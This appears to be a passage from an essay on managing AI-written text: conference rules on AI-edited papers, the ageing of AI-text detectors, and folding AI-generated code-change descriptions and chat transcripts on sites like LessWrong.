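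NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, 18% of the total, and asked for evidence on 123 more. Authors had to provide a version from before the AI edits, a version from just after them and the final paper, and show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The organisers admitted that authors who use AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who don't. They thought authors should have to prove the difference, since reviewers would otherwise have to.

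A detector's record can also go out of date. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter reported that new AI submissions had become much harder to recognise, and expected people to be unable to recognise them within months. In Epoch's test more than a year later, Pangram still caught every passage a model had written from a simple request. But the test covered the models and detectors of June 2026, and newer models have appeared since.

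### Folding AI text away

Programmers have an easier way to deal with text that may not be worth reading. Many websites let them fold a passage under a one-line heading, which readers can click to see the rest. In November 2026 Willison advised programmers to hide AI-written descriptions of their changes this way. Coding agents now make most of the changes to his own projects, and he thinks they write great descriptions, although his headline calls such text "slop".

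The software engineer Kenton Varda had gone further in July, when he barred his team from using AI to write any descriptions of changes. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, he complained that the descriptions listed details he could easily see in the code and left out the framing he needed to understand its purpose. Folding such a description would save him from reading it, but he would still lack the explanation. Somebody who knows the purpose has to write it above the fold, in a sentence such as "this keeps customers logged in when the server restarts".

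Under LessWrong's 2025 rules, authors could already put AI text of any quality, such as the transcript of a useful chat, in a labelled fold, as long as the post made sense without it. Readers who want a short message get one, and anyone who wants the longer text can still read it. Authors also don't have to polish text that few people will open.

Folds and labels work only if the reader's software shows them. One LessWrong user follows the site through a feed reader that drops the marking around AI blocks, and asked for an indicator written in ordinary words. An AI reader could also lose the marking and report a model's text as the author's own.
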